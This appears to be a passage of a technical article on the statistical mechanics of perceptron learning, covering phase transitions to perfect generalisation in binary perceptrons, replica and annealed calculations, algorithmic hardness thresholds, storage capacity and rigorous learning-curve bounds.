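| α = βm/N | Overlap R | Generalisation error ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.097 |
| 100 | 0.9995 | 0.010 |

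For large α the error approaches 1/α, so halving the error takes twice as many examples. The high-temperature limit doesn't give the correct constant in front of 1/α at ordinary temperatures, but according to Biehl, more complete calculations also give the 1/α form.

### Binary weights: a sudden drop

The formula for the error is the same for binary weights, but the entropy now comes from counting weight vectors. Each of the student's weights either matches the teacher's, which adds 1/N to the overlap R, or has the opposite sign, which subtracts 1/N. If a fraction p of the weights is flipped, then R = 1 − 2p, so p = (1 − R)/2.

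The number of students with k flipped weights is the number of ways to choose k weights out of N. For N = 100 the shells look like this:

| Flipped weights | Number of students | Overlap R | Generalisation error ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 10²⁹ | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | about 1.7 × 10¹³ | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.064 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Taking the logarithm of this number and dividing by N gives, for large N,

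s(R) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), with p = (1 − R)/2.

Physicists call this function the entropy of mixing, because it also counts the ways to arrange two kinds of atoms on a fixed set of sites. It equals ln 2, or 0.69, at R = 0, where half the weights are flipped. It is zero at R = 1, because only one student has the teacher's weights.

That one student makes no mistakes, so its energy is zero as well, and f(1) = 0 for every α. Whether the ensemble consists of perfect students depends on whether any other shell has a free energy below zero. Biehl plots the free energy at three values of α, and one can calculate its turning points from the formulas:

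| α = βm/N | Minimum below R = 1 | Error there | Free energy there | Highest point between this minimum and R = 1 | Free energy at R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | R ≈ 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.062 | +0.040 at R ≈ 0.98 | 0 |
| 1.8 | R ≈ 0.63 | 0.28 | +0.031 | +0.065 at R ≈ 0.95 | 0 |
| 2.2 | none | – | – | none | 0 |

At α = 1.5, students with about a quarter of their weights wrong have the lowest free energy. It is 0.062 per weight below that of the perfect student, so in a perceptron with 1,000 weights these students together outweigh the perfect one by a factor of exp(62), or about 10²⁷. At α = 1.8, the perfect student outweighs all the others by a factor of about 10¹³ in a perceptron of the same size. At α = 2.2, the free energy decreases all the way from R = 0 to R = 1.

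The change of sign occurs at α ≈ 1.69. Just below this value, a typical student has 21% of its weights wrong and an error of about 0.30; just above it, both figures are zero. With 1,000 weights, the odds go from ten to one against the perfect student to ten to one in its favour as α increases by about 0.015. In the thermodynamic limit the change is a jump, which makes it a first-order transition, like the freezing of water.

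The minimum with poor generalisation does not disappear at 1.69. Setting the derivative of the free energy to zero gives

α = (π/2) √(1 − R²) ln((1 + R)/(1 − R)).

The right-hand side is zero at R = 0, rises to about 2.08 at R ≈ 0.83, and falls back to zero at R = 1, so any α below 2.08 has two solutions. The solution with the smaller overlap is the minimum, and the other is the top of the barrier between that minimum and the perfect student. The two solutions merge at α ≈ 2.08, where the error is about 0.19. Above that value of α, neither this minimum nor the barrier exists.

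VC theory does not predict this difference. The binary perceptron has 2^N hypotheses, so its VC dimension is at most N. The spherical perceptron's VC dimension is N, so both get the same kind of bound. *Variational studies and replica symmetry breaking in the generalization problem* (Botelho, Mattos and Caticha, 2000) cites the binary perceptron as a case in which a theory that must hold for every distribution of examples misses an important feature of a particular one.

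### Why only one of the curves jumps

The two perceptrons have similar entropy curves near ε = 0.5, where most students are, but the curves differ near ε = 0. Substituting R = cos(πε) turns the spherical perceptron's entropy into ln sin(πε), which behaves like ln ε when ε is small. For the binary perceptron, Martin and Mahoney derive the small-error form −(π²/2) ε² ln ε in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*. The energy is αε for both. The table compares the three quantities at α = 2, with the spherical entropy measured from its value at ε = 0.5.

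| Error ε | Energy αε | Binary entropy | Spherical entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.115 | −1.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0023 | −3.46 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.00003 | −5.76 |

For continuous weights, an entropy of ln ε means that the volume of students with error ε is proportional to ε^N. Halving the error divides this volume by 2^N, which lowers the entropy by 0.69 per weight however small the error already is. It also lowers the energy by αε/2, but this reduction shrinks with ε and eventually no longer outweighs the loss of entropy. Minimising αε − ln ε gives the balance between the two at ε = 1/α, which is the gradual curve again. At ε = 0 the entropy is minus infinity, so perfect students do not dominate the ensemble at any finite α.

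For binary weights, moving from the perfect student to a small error ε increases the entropy by an amount proportional to ε² ln(1/ε) and the energy by an amount proportional to ε. When ε is small enough, the energy increase is always larger, so the perfect student is at a local minimum of the free energy for every α above zero. It dominates the ensemble once there are enough examples to raise the free energy of the distant shells above zero as well, which happens at a finite α.

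The factor ε² comes from the square root in the overlap formula. If k of the N weights are wrong and k is much smaller than N, the error is approximately (2/π)√(k/N). In a perceptron with 10,000 weights, one wrong weight produces an error of 0.64%, and 100 wrong weights produce 6.4%. The first wrong weight therefore adds as much error as an increase from 100 wrong weights to 121. Because of the square root, this task also lacks the nearly perfect rivals that undermined the gap explanation for the majority task. With 50 binary weights and random inputs, even the nearest rival has an error of about 9%.

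Even this gap closes as the perceptron grows, because the error caused by one wrong weight shrinks as 1/√N. The jump in the thermodynamic limit therefore requires only that students with small errors be too few for their number to offset their mistakes, not that there be a gap in the possible errors.

Binary weights do not guarantee a sudden drop to zero error either. In *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1991) compared the usual binary perceptron, which outputs only the sign of the weighted sum, with one that outputs the sum itself. The usual perceptron has a transition to perfect generalisation at all temperatures. The linear one has a transition only at low temperatures, and it leads to good but imperfect generalisation, after which the error declines exponentially.

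The high-temperature formulas show why. For a linear output, the error can be defined as half the mean squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs, which equals 1 − R. This error is proportional to the number of wrong weights rather than to its square root, so the first wrong weight raises the error no more than any other. The entropy gained from a small fraction p of wrong weights is about −p ln p. For small enough p this exceeds any energy proportional to p, so the ensemble always contains some students with errors. Minimising α(1 − R) − s(R) gives R = tanh α, so the remaining error is about 2 exp(−2α) for large α and reaches zero only in the limit of infinite α.

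### From high to ordinary temperatures

The numbers 1.69 and 2.08 are values of βm/N in the high-temperature limit. At a temperature of 100, they correspond to about 170 and 208 examples per weight. At T = 0, β is infinite, so finding the number of examples per weight requires a separate calculation. *Teacher-student learning for a binary perceptron with quantum fluctuations* (2021) puts the zero-temperature jump at about 1.245 examples per weight and the end of the metastable state at about 1.492.

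At both extremes, learning nevertheless starts in a poor state and then jumps to perfect generalisation, and the poor state survives as a second minimum over a range of α. Seung and colleagues compared the high-temperature and annealed theories with an exact treatment of perceptron learning that used the replica method, a technique for averaging the logarithm of the partition function. Both approximations predicted the generalisation error very well for realisable rules. In the 1991 paper, simulations of the discrete perceptrons agreed with the approximate theory quantitatively at high temperatures and qualitatively at low ones.

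Seung and colleagues found that the agreement generally fails for unrealisable rules. In *Unrealizable Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks*, fairly small amounts of noise removed the jump.

### Trapping and hysteresis

The free energy shows which students dominate the Gibbs ensemble, but not how long a learner takes to reach them. The usual way to sample the ensemble is a Monte Carlo simulation. The program picks a weight at random and counts the training mistakes with and without flipping it. It accepts the flip if the number of mistakes does not increase, and accepts a flip that adds k mistakes with probability exp(−βk). Given enough time, the student visits each setting of the weights with the frequency given by the Gibbs ensemble.

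For α between 1.69 and 2.08, "enough time" can be very long. A simulation that starts from random weights quickly settles near the minimum with poor generalisation. This minimum is now metastable, since the perfect student has a lower free energy. To reach the perfect student, the simulation has to pass through overlaps where the free energy is higher. At α = 1.8 the barrier is 0.034 per weight above the metastable minimum, and the waiting time grows roughly as exp(0.034N). This factor is about 30 for a perceptron with 100 weights, but about 10¹⁵ for one with 1,000. At α = 2.0 the barrier is only about 0.005 per weight, and the factor for 1,000 weights is a few hundred.

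The error of a large perceptron trained in this way therefore keeps declining slowly after 1.69, from 0.30 to about 0.19, and drops to zero only near 2.08. The extra examples are not needed to identify the teacher, but they remove the barrier that keeps the simulation from reaching it.

The sudden change in error occurs at a different α when α is decreasing. If a simulation starts with the perfect student and the experimenter lowers α by removing examples or raising the temperature, the student remains at a local minimum as α falls below 2.08 and then below 1.69. At α = 1.5, leaving that minimum means climbing a barrier of 0.040 per weight, which is practically impossible with 1,000 weights. At α = 0.5 the barrier is only 0.003 per weight, and the simulation soon escapes. Over a wide range of α, the error therefore depends on whether α has been rising or falling. This is hysteresis, the same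 dependence on history seen in magnets that stay magnetised after the external field is gone. Kinzel describes metastable states and hysteresis loops as characteristic of this transition, and Biehl reports that Monte Carlo simulations of training have shown hysteresis as α varies.

Trapping is more severe at low temperatures. Sompolinsky and colleagues found that for intermediate numbers of examples, the state of perfect generalisation coexists with a metastable spin-glass state. A spin glass is a disordered magnet that can freeze into any of a very large number of arrangements separated by high barriers. In learning, the equivalent is many separate groups of students that make few training mistakes but bear little resemblance to the teacher.

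Botelho and colleagues summarise the implications for practical algorithms. Finding binary weights that fit a given set of examples is an NP-complete problem, and no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of N. Horner's work indicated that learning times grow exponentially with N for this perceptron. Simulated annealing of the number of training mistakes, with the temperature lowered at a constant rate, also failed to reach the perfect solution.

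Several groups avoided the barriers by letting the weights vary continuously during training, because learning with continuous weights is much easier. The simplest version trains an ordinary perceptron and then "clips" it, replacing each weight by its sign. Solla and Winther's procedure handled one example at a time and used the knowledge that the teacher's weights are binary. It learned quickly but could not reach the exact solution in finite time.

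Botelho and colleagues kept the weights binary and varied the penalty for training mistakes, looking for penalties that would make the student as good as possible before the jump. Some penalties did better than the Gibbs ensemble in the phase of poor generalisation, but the jump to perfect generalisation then took more examples. Changing the penalty changes the energy, and so the number of examples at which the jump happens, but not the number of students at each overlap.

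## Average and typical training sets: finding the true threshold

At high temperature, practically every training set gives the same learning curve, so it doesn't matter whether one averages the number of surviving hypotheses or its logarithm. At zero temperature the choice matters, because a hypothesis must fit every example to survive, and two training sets of the same size can leave very different numbers of survivors. For the binary perceptron, the average number of wrong survivors stops growing exponentially with the number of weights at α = 1.448, where α = m/N is again the number of examples per weight. With a typical training set, the teacher is already the only survivor at about α = 1.245.

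### How rare training sets dominate the average

Suppose an error shell contains a billion hypotheses with an error of 0.5, so each has a 50% chance of fitting a random example. Each example would eliminate close to half of a large group if the hypotheses failed independently, but similar hypotheses tend to fail on the same examples. In an extreme case, each example leaves either 90% or 10% of the remaining hypotheses, with equal probability. The average fraction left is still 50%, so after 20 examples the average number of survivors is 10⁹/2²⁰, or about 950.

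A typical training set contains about ten examples of each kind. It leaves 10⁹ × 0.9¹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰ hypotheses, or about 0.03, so usually none survives. Training sets in which at least 17 of the 20 examples are lenient contribute 87% of the average. Only about one training set in 780 is like this, so a sample of 100 would probably include none.

Averaging the logarithm of the number of survivors removes the distortion. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025) explain in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks* that this number behaves like a product of many random factors. Its logarithm is then a sum of many random terms, which usually stays close to its average. In the example, the average logarithm of the surviving fraction is −1.20 per training example, which describes a typical training set, whereas the logarithm of the average fraction is −0.69.

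Physicists call the average of the logarithm the quenched average, and the logarithm of the average the annealed one. Let Z be the number of students that fit the training set, and let ⟨ ⟩ denote an average over training sets. The logarithm is a concave function (its graph bends downwards), so Jensen's inequality gives

⟨ln Z⟩ ≤ ln⟨Z⟩.

The annealed approximation can therefore overstate the typical number of survivors but never understate it, at least on the logarithmic scale. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least one wrong student survives is at most the average number of wrong survivors. If that average falls to zero as the network grows, almost every training set eliminates every wrong student. But a large average does not imply that wrong students survive a typical training set, so this count gives only an upper limit on the number of examples needed.

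### The average count reaches zero at 1.448

In the binary perceptron, a student with error ε has a fraction sin²(πε/2) of its weights wrong. This fraction determines the entropy s(ε), which is the same as in the high-temperature model. Adding the zero-temperature energy term gives the exponent per weight of the average number of survivors at error ε, s(ε) + α ln(1 − ε). The exponent is positive for small α and reaches zero at α = s(ε)/[−ln(1 − ε)]. Above this value of α, the average number of survivors at error ε shrinks exponentially with N.

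| Error ε | Weights that are wrong | Entropy s(ε) | −ln(1 − ε) | Load at which the exponent is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4% | 0.115 | 0.105 | 1.09 |
| 0.2 | 9.5% | 0.315 | 0.223 | 1.41 |
| 0.255 | 15.2% | 0.4262 | 0.2944 | 1.448 |
| 0.3 | 20.6% | 0.509 | 0.357 | 1.43 |
| 0.4 | 34.5% | 0.645 | 0.511 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.00 |

Students with an error of 0.5 are the most numerous, and their shell empties at one example per weight. The shell near ε = 0.26 empties last, because its entropy is largest relative to the energy penalty per example. Dividing that entropy by the penalty, 0.4262/0.2944, gives the threshold of 1.448 examples per weight. According to Haussler and colleagues, this bound was already known from Gardner and Derrida's work.

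In *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, Baum and Lyuu (1991) proved that a transition exists. For inputs with random ±1 components, they showed that with at least 2.0821N examples, the probability that any binary perceptron other than the target fits them all shrinks exponentially in √N. Their numerical results suggested that as few as 1.5N examples would be enough.

Baum and Lyuu's figure of 2.0821 is a number of examples per weight, for students that must make no training errors. It agrees to four decimals with a different quantity, the value of βm/N at which the metastable state, an obstacle to training, disappears in the high-temperature model. The agreement may come from a common simplification in proofs, (1 − ε)^m ≤ exp(−εm), which turns the zero-temperature energy term into the high-temperature one.

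In *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, Lyuu and Rivin (1992) lowered the figure to 1.44797. They proved that the expected number of wrong survivors shrinks exponentially in √N above this load and grows exponentially in N below it. They also did numerical calculations for perceptrons with up to 1,000,002 weights.

The square root comes from the students closest to the teacher. N students have exactly one wrong weight, and each has an error of about 0.64/√N. With 10,000 weights and 14,480 examples, such a student would make 92 mistakes on average, and the expected number of these students that make none is about 10⁻³⁶. Once the large shell near ε = 0.26 no longer contains students that make no mistakes, such students are even rarer further from the teacher.

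Lyuu and Rivin's result is also the best that this kind of proof can give. Below 1.448 the average number of wrong survivors is very large, so a more accurate estimate of the average cannot lower the threshold. Finding out what happens in a typical training set requires a different calculation.

### The replica method and the threshold of 1.245

That calculation requires the average of ln Z, which is hard to obtain because the logarithm of a sum over 2^N students does not split into simpler parts. Physicists used the replica method, which they had developed for spin glasses and which Elizabeth Gardner applied to the perceptron. It starts from the identity

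⟨ln Z⟩ = limit of (⟨Zⁿ⟩ − 1)/n as n → 0.

In the example with lenient and strict training examples, the surviving fraction Z after one example is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The expression on the right is then −0.5 for n = 1, −1.08 for n = 0.1 and −1.19 for n = 0.01. As n shrinks toward 0, it approaches −1.20, the average of ln Z.

When n is a whole number, Zⁿ counts the ways to choose n students, called replicas, that all fit the same training set. Zⁿ is much easier to average than the logarithm of Z. For random inputs, the probability that all n students answer an example correctly depends only on their overlaps with one another and with the teacher, so the sum over a huge number of students reduces to a calculation with a few overlaps. For large N, one set of overlaps dominates, just as one error shell dominates the average count. When n = 1, this is exactly the annealed calculation.

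The theorist then guesses a pattern for the overlaps. The usual guess is the simplest one, replica symmetry, in which every pair of replicas has the same overlap and every replica has the same overlap with the teacher. Finally, the theorist takes the formula derived for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and lets n go to zero.

Neither step had a proof. A formula that holds for whole-number n may not hold for fractional n. The calculation also lets N go to infinity before n goes to zero, whereas the identity requires the opposite order. Haussler and colleagues avoided the method because, they noted, nobody had rigorously justified swapping the limits. The guess about the overlaps can also be wrong, as it was for perceptrons trained on random labels.

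When the student and teacher are of the same type, there is a good argument for the symmetric guess. Suppose we pick the teacher at random from the 2^N binary perceptrons. Someone who sees only the training set cannot tell the teacher from a randomly chosen survivor, so the typical overlap between two survivors must equal that between a survivor and the teacher. This equality, which physicists call the Nishimori condition, leaves a single unknown, the overlap R.

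Lucibello and Malatesta plot the resulting entropy against R for several values of α. The curve always has a maximum at R = 1, where the entropy is zero because there is only one teacher. A second maximum lies at smaller R. Its height is ln 2 before training, when no student has been ruled out, and it falls as examples accumulate, reaching zero at α ≈ 1.245. Below this load, a typical training set leaves exponentially many wrong students, and nothing in the data distinguishes the teacher from them. Above it, the teacher's maximum is higher, and the generalisation error jumps to zero.

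At 1.245 examples per weight, the exponent of the average count is still about 0.065, at an error near 0.29. For a perceptron with 1,000 weights and 1,245 examples, this gives an average of roughly 10²⁸ wrong survivors, although a typical training set of this size is at the threshold where none remain. Nearly all of the average comes from rare training sets.

The annealed approximation therefore correctly predicts a jump to perfect generalisation for this problem, but places it about 16% too late. Haussler and colleagues report that the replica picture agrees with exhaustive searches of perceptrons with up to 32 weights, which have about four billion possible settings. This is only modest support for the exact threshold, because with 32 weights the replica and annealed thresholds correspond to about 40 and 46 examples, and the drop in error is gradual at that size.

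### A proof of the replica formula

*Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) proved that the replica formula is correct for a broad class of single-layer models. In these models, the output can be almost any function of the weighted sum of the inputs, with or without noise. The inputs are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one, and the teacher's weights come independently from a fixed distribution. The learner knows this distribution and the output function but not the weights.

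Barbier and colleagues prove the replica formula without using replicas or fractional values of n. They build a continuous path of intermediate problems from the original network to a collection of simple problems, each with a single unknown number, that can be solved directly. They then track how the logarithm of Z changes along the path and obtain upper and lower bounds that meet at the replica formula.

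The theorem proves the formula for the threshold but not its numerical value. Barbier and colleagues evaluated the formula numerically for the binary perceptron and obtained 1.249, without a rigorous bound on the numerical error. The other calculations give 1.245. The difference is about four examples for a perceptron with 1,000 weights, which is small compared with the gap between either value and 1.448.

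The theorem also shows that above the threshold, the fraction of wrong weights in a randomly chosen survivor tends to zero. That alone would allow a few wrong weights, but the average count rules them out. In the table, the shells with errors up to 0.1 are already empty on average, apart from the teacher, at a load of 1.09. A typical survivor beyond the threshold lies within this region, so it must be the teacher.

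### Finding the teacher takes more examples

Even when only one student fits the data, finding it may be very hard. With 1,000 weights there are about 10³⁰¹ candidates, far too many to search exhaustively. Barbier and colleagues compared the theoretical threshold with the performance of approximate message passing, one of the best practical methods for such problems.

The algorithm keeps an estimate of each weight and a measure of its uncertainty. Each estimate can be any number between −1 and +1. In each round the algorithm predicts the labels from the current estimates, then uses the discrepancies to correct the estimates. For very large networks, a pair of equations gives the overlap between the estimates and the teacher after every round. The overlap stops changing at exactly the values where the entropy curve from the replica calculation has a stationary point.

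This explains why message passing fails even when the data are sufficient. Its initial estimate contains no information about the teacher, so its overlap with the teacher starts near zero and rises until it reaches the first maximum. As long as the maximum with poor generalisation exists, the algorithm stops there, even though the teacher's maximum is higher. The poor maximum disappears at α ≈ 1.493 according to Barbier and colleagues, or 1.492 according to Lucibello and Malatesta. Beyond that load, message passing recovers the teacher.

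A perceptron with 1,000 weights thus needs about 1,245 examples to determine the rule, and about 1,490 before message passing can find it. Barbier and colleagues call the range between these loads the hard phase. The figures assume random inputs, error-free labels and a very large network. Barbier and colleagues found no hard phase for teachers in which some weights are zero and the rest are normally distributed. For these teachers, the error declines smoothly and message passing achieves the lowest possible error at every load.

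No one knows whether another efficient algorithm could succeed in the hard phase, but Barbier and colleagues conjecture that none exists. In 2025, Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote in *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* that in general no known efficient algorithm recovers the teacher below the point where the poor maximum disappears. They cite numerical evidence that a form of simulated annealing with several coupled copies of the student also fails below that point. They note an exception in related problems where every constraint is an exclusive-or of a few bits. There the poor maximum persists to very large numbers of examples, yet standard methods for solving linear equations find the answer quickly. A metastable state is thus strong evidence of difficulty, but it does not prove that every efficient method will fail.

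Benedetti and colleagues show how wide the gap can become in a square wave perceptron, whose output alternates between +1 and −1 as the weighted sum increases. As the alternation gets faster, the load at which the data determine the teacher falls towards one example per weight, while the load at which message passing succeeds grows without limit. No binary perceptron can determine the teacher with fewer examples than one per weight, because each label carries at most one bit of information and the teacher has N bits.

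A simpler variant shows one reason for this. The reversed wedge perceptron gives the usual answer when the magnitude of the weighted sum is above a threshold γ, and the opposite answer when it is below. In an ordinary perceptron, the average of all the inputs labelled +1 points slightly towards the teacher's weights, which gives an algorithm a direction to start in. In the reversed wedge perceptron, this bias disappears at γ = √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18. Correlations between pairs of input components can't replace it, because they carry no information about the teacher at any value of γ. Near this point, message passing needs roughly 0.68/|γ − 1.18| examples per weight, which is about 68 when γ is 0.01 away.

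Below 1.245 examples per weight, the data don't determine the teacher, but an algorithm can still look for any student that fits them. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists four algorithms that solve the teacher–student problem outside a window from about 1.0 to 1.5 examples per weight. In the upper part of that window only the teacher fits, but in the lower part many students fit and the algorithms still have trouble finding one.

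The students that such algorithms do find are not typical survivors either. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* reports that some of their properties differ from those the theory predicts for a random survivor, so the algorithms must favour certain kinds of solution. The replica calculation gives the error of a student drawn at random from the version space, so below the threshold these algorithms can have a different learning curve on the same data.

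### Random labels: a storage capacity of 0.83

The number 0.83, which often appears alongside these thresholds, comes from a different problem, called the storage problem. It is the largest number of random examples per weight that a binary perceptron can typically fit. There is no teacher, and each label is +1 or −1 at random, regardless of the input. A perceptron that fits these examples therefore still has a 50% error on new ones.

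Any given student fits m random labels with probability 2⁻ᵐ, so on average 2^(N−m) students fit them all. This average falls below one once α exceeds 1, which gives an upper limit on the capacity. Information theory gives the same limit, since N binary weights cannot store more than N random bits.

Replica symmetry fails here. Gardner and Derrida's symmetric solution put the capacity at 4/π, or about 1.27, which exceeds the limit of one bit per weight. Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, noted that the entropy of this solution becomes negative above about 0.83, which is impossible for the logarithm of a whole number of students. Using two different overlaps between replicas instead of one, they obtained a capacity of 0.83, exactly where the symmetric entropy reaches zero. They considered this marginally compatible with the value of 0.75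 ± 0.05 from simulations of rather small systems.

Proving the threshold took more than three decades. According to Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, Ding and Sun proved in 2019 that solutions exist below 0.833, and Huang proved in 2024 that none exist above it. Both proofs relied on numerical conditions that other researchers have since verified.

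At a load of 0.9, a typical set of random labels has no solution, while a typical set of labels from a teacher still has exponentially many. The teacher guarantees one solution, and the way the labels are generated explains the others. For a randomly chosen teacher, the probability of a particular set of labels is proportional to the number of students that produce it. Unlike random labelling, the teacher–student problem therefore favours sets of labels with many solutions.

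Fitting random labels also has a gap between what is possible and what algorithms achieve. The best proven guarantee Li and Schoenbach cite is for an online algorithm by Jo and Lee, which works up to a load of 0.327. An online algorithm sets the weights one at a time and never revises them. At every load, almost all solutions are isolated, with no other solution nearby. Li and Schoenbach proved that the probability that an online algorithm finds an isolated solution tends to zero as the perceptron grows. When only the last few weights remain, at most one way of setting them leads to an isolated solution, so the algorithm would have to choose every sign correctly. The solutions online algorithms find must therefore be among the tiny minority with others nearby.

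## 1994 to 1996: rigorous bounds from counting hypotheses at each error level

Using the average number of survivors overestimates the binary perceptron's threshold, but when the average number of bad hypotheses that survive is very small, nearly every training set leaves none. This second result can be proved without replicas, and Haussler and colleagues built a general theory on it in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, which appeared at a conference in 1994 and in a journal in 1996. Among his coauthors, Seung and Tishby had taken part in the perceptron calculations of 1990 to 1992, while Kearns, like Haussler, worked on the mathematical theory of learning. The basic theory applies to finite classes and realisable rules.

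### From the size of the class to a sum over shells

Choose an error ε and ask how likely it is that some hypothesis worse than ε fits all m training examples. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound, and here it gives

Pr[a hypothesis worse than ε survives] ≤ Σ (1 − ε_h)^m,

where the sum runs over all hypotheses h whose error ε_h is greater than ε. The right-hand side is the average number of survivors worse than ε. If it is at most δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ every surviving hypothesis has an error of at most ε. The learner may choose among the survivors in any way it likes.

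The union bound is exact only if no two bad hypotheses can survive the same training set. Similar hypotheses tend to survive together, so it usually overstates the probability. Haussler and colleagues accepted this loss and worked on a second one, which comes from a common shortcut. Each hypothesis in the sum survives with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, and the class F contains |F| hypotheses, so the sum is at most |F|(1 − ε)^m. Setting this equal to δ and simplifying shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every survivor has an error of at most

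ln(|F|/δ)/m.

This cardinality bound requires only the size of the class and holds for every target and input distribution. It has the same 1/m shape for every problem because it treats all bad hypotheses as if their errors were just above ε.

The remedy is to give each hypothesis its actual error. If Q_j hypotheses have the error ε_j, the sum becomes

Σ Q_j(1 − ε_j)^m,

taken over the shells worse than ε. This shell decomposition loses nothing beyond the union bound itself.

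The invented class from the beginning has 1,000,000 hypotheses with error 0.4, 100 with error 0.05 and one perfect hypothesis. The table compares the error that each method can guarantee for this class with 99% probability.

| Examples m | Cardinality bound | Shell sum |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 37 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 369 | just under 0.05 | 0 |

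The cardinality bound takes 369 examples to rule out everything but the perfect hypothesis, because it allows for a million hypotheses with an error near 0.05 when only 100 hypotheses have such an error. The shell sum takes 180 examples. It also drops suddenly at 37 and 180 examples, which the cardinality bound doesn't show.

### The bound for large classes

A large network has too many shells for the sum to be easy to interpret. Haussler and colleagues therefore considered a sequence of ever larger classes, indexed by N, each with its own target and input distribution. Their method requires the user to supply a scaling function and an entropy bound.

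The scaling function t(N) sets the unit for counting examples, so that m = αt(N). The appropriate unit depends on the problem. For the binary perceptron, t(N) is N, the number of weights, so α is the number of examples per weight, as before.

A permissible entropy bound is a continuous function s(ε) that is at least (ln Q_j)/t(N) at every error level ε_j, once N is large enough. It can exceed the true entropy, but a tighter function gives a better result. For the binary perceptron, the entropy of mixing is permissible at every N.

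Each term in the shell sum is then at most

exp{t(N)[s(ε_j) + α ln(1 − ε_j)]}.

Let ε* be the largest error at which the entropy s(ε) is at least as large as the energy term −α ln(1 − ε). On a graph, this is the rightmost point where the two curves cross. The main result, Theorem 4, is that for any τ > 0, every surviving hypothesis has an error of at most ε* + τ with probability approaching one as N and m grow at a fixed load α.

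The proof uses the fact that the energy exceeds the entropy at all errors above ε* + τ. Since both curves are continuous, the difference is at least some positive number Δ throughout this range. Each shell in this range therefore has at most exp(−t(N)Δ) survivors on average. With r(N) shells, the average total is at most r(N)exp(−t(N)Δ), which goes to zero if r(N) grows more slowly than any exponential of t(N). By the union bound, the probability of a survivor in this range also goes to zero. If there are too many error levels, one can group nearby levels and assign every hypothesis in a group the lowest error in that group.

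For a binary perceptron with 1,000 weights and 1,260 examples, the energy and entropy curves cross at an error of about 0.40. At 0.45 the energy exceeds the entropy by 0.072 per weight, and the difference grows at larger errors. Each error level above 0.45 therefore contains, on average, fewer than 10⁻³¹ perceptrons that fit all the examples. There are fewer than 1,000 such levels, so the probability that any perceptron with an error above 0.45 fits all the examples is below 10⁻²⁸.

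Physicists use the same exponent in the annealed approximation to estimate the error of a hypothesis drawn at random from the version space. Theorem 4 uses it in an upper bound on the error of every hypothesis in the version space.

### Reading the learning curve from a graph

As examples accumulate, the entropy curve stays fixed and the energy curve gets steeper. The energy curve starts at the origin and is nearly a straight line with slope α, bending upwards at large errors. The bound at a given load α is the largest error at which the two curves meet. Plotting this error against α gives what Haussler and colleagues call the scaled learning curve.

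There is an equivalent calculation without a graph. As before, the shell at error ε empties at the load

α = s(ε)/[−ln(1 − ε)].

The bound is the largest error whose shell has not yet emptied.

The simplest entropy curve is flat, with s(ε) = 1 at every error. The crossing is then at 1 − exp(−1/α), which is 0.63 at α = 1, 0.39 at α = 2 and 0.095 at α = 10, and approximately 1/α for large α. Using a flat curve amounts to assuming that every shell is as large as the whole class, so the result is the cardinality bound again.

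The binary perceptron's entropy curve has a single peak, at ε = 0.5. At α = 0.7 the bound is 0.60, which is worse than guessing, because perceptrons with most of their weights opposite to the teacher's may still survive. As α increases, the crossing of the energy and entropy curves moves slowly along the steep right-hand side of the peak, reaching 0.50 at α = 1. It then moves faster, passing 0.40 at α = 1.26 and reaching 0.25 at α = 1.448, where the two curves just touch. At any higher α they meet only at the origin, so the bound jumps from 0.25 to zero.

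A single peak can also produce a jump to a smaller but nonzero error. This happens if the entropy curve rises steeply from the origin before it climbs to the peak. Once the energy curve is above the peak, it still crosses the steep part at a small error, and the bound declines gradually from there.

With two peaks there can be two jumps, the first from the large errors to the small ones and the second to zero. A third peak between them may change nothing at all. Haussler and colleagues call this shadowing. A class with three narrow peaks is enough to show how it works:

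| Error ε | Entropy s(ε) | Load at which the shell empties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.95 |

The bound is 0.40 until α = 1.17. By then the shell at 0.20 is already empty, so the bound drops straight to 0.05, and then to zero at α = 1.95. Removing the shell at 0.20 would not change this curve, even though the shell contains about 10⁸⁷ hypotheses for N = 1,000. If its entropy were 0.30 instead of 0.20, it would empty at α = 1.34, and the bound would be 0.20 between α = 1.17 and α = 1.34.

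The horizontal stretches in this example come from the narrow peaks. Broader peaks make the bound decline gradually between jumps, as in the binary perceptron.

### The worst survivor and a random survivor

The rightmost crossing of the entropy and energy curves gives an upper bound on the error of the worst hypothesis that still fits the examples. A learner that picks at random among the hypotheses that fit will usually do better. The annealed estimate of this learner's error is the error level where entropy minus energy is greatest.

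In the binary perceptron at α = 1, entropy exceeds energy for errors between about 0.085 and 0.50. With high probability, all survivors except the teacher lie in this range, so the upper bound on error is about 0.50. Entropy exceeds energy by the most at an error of about 0.33, which is the estimate for a random survivor. The bound and the estimate both drop to zero at α = 1.448.

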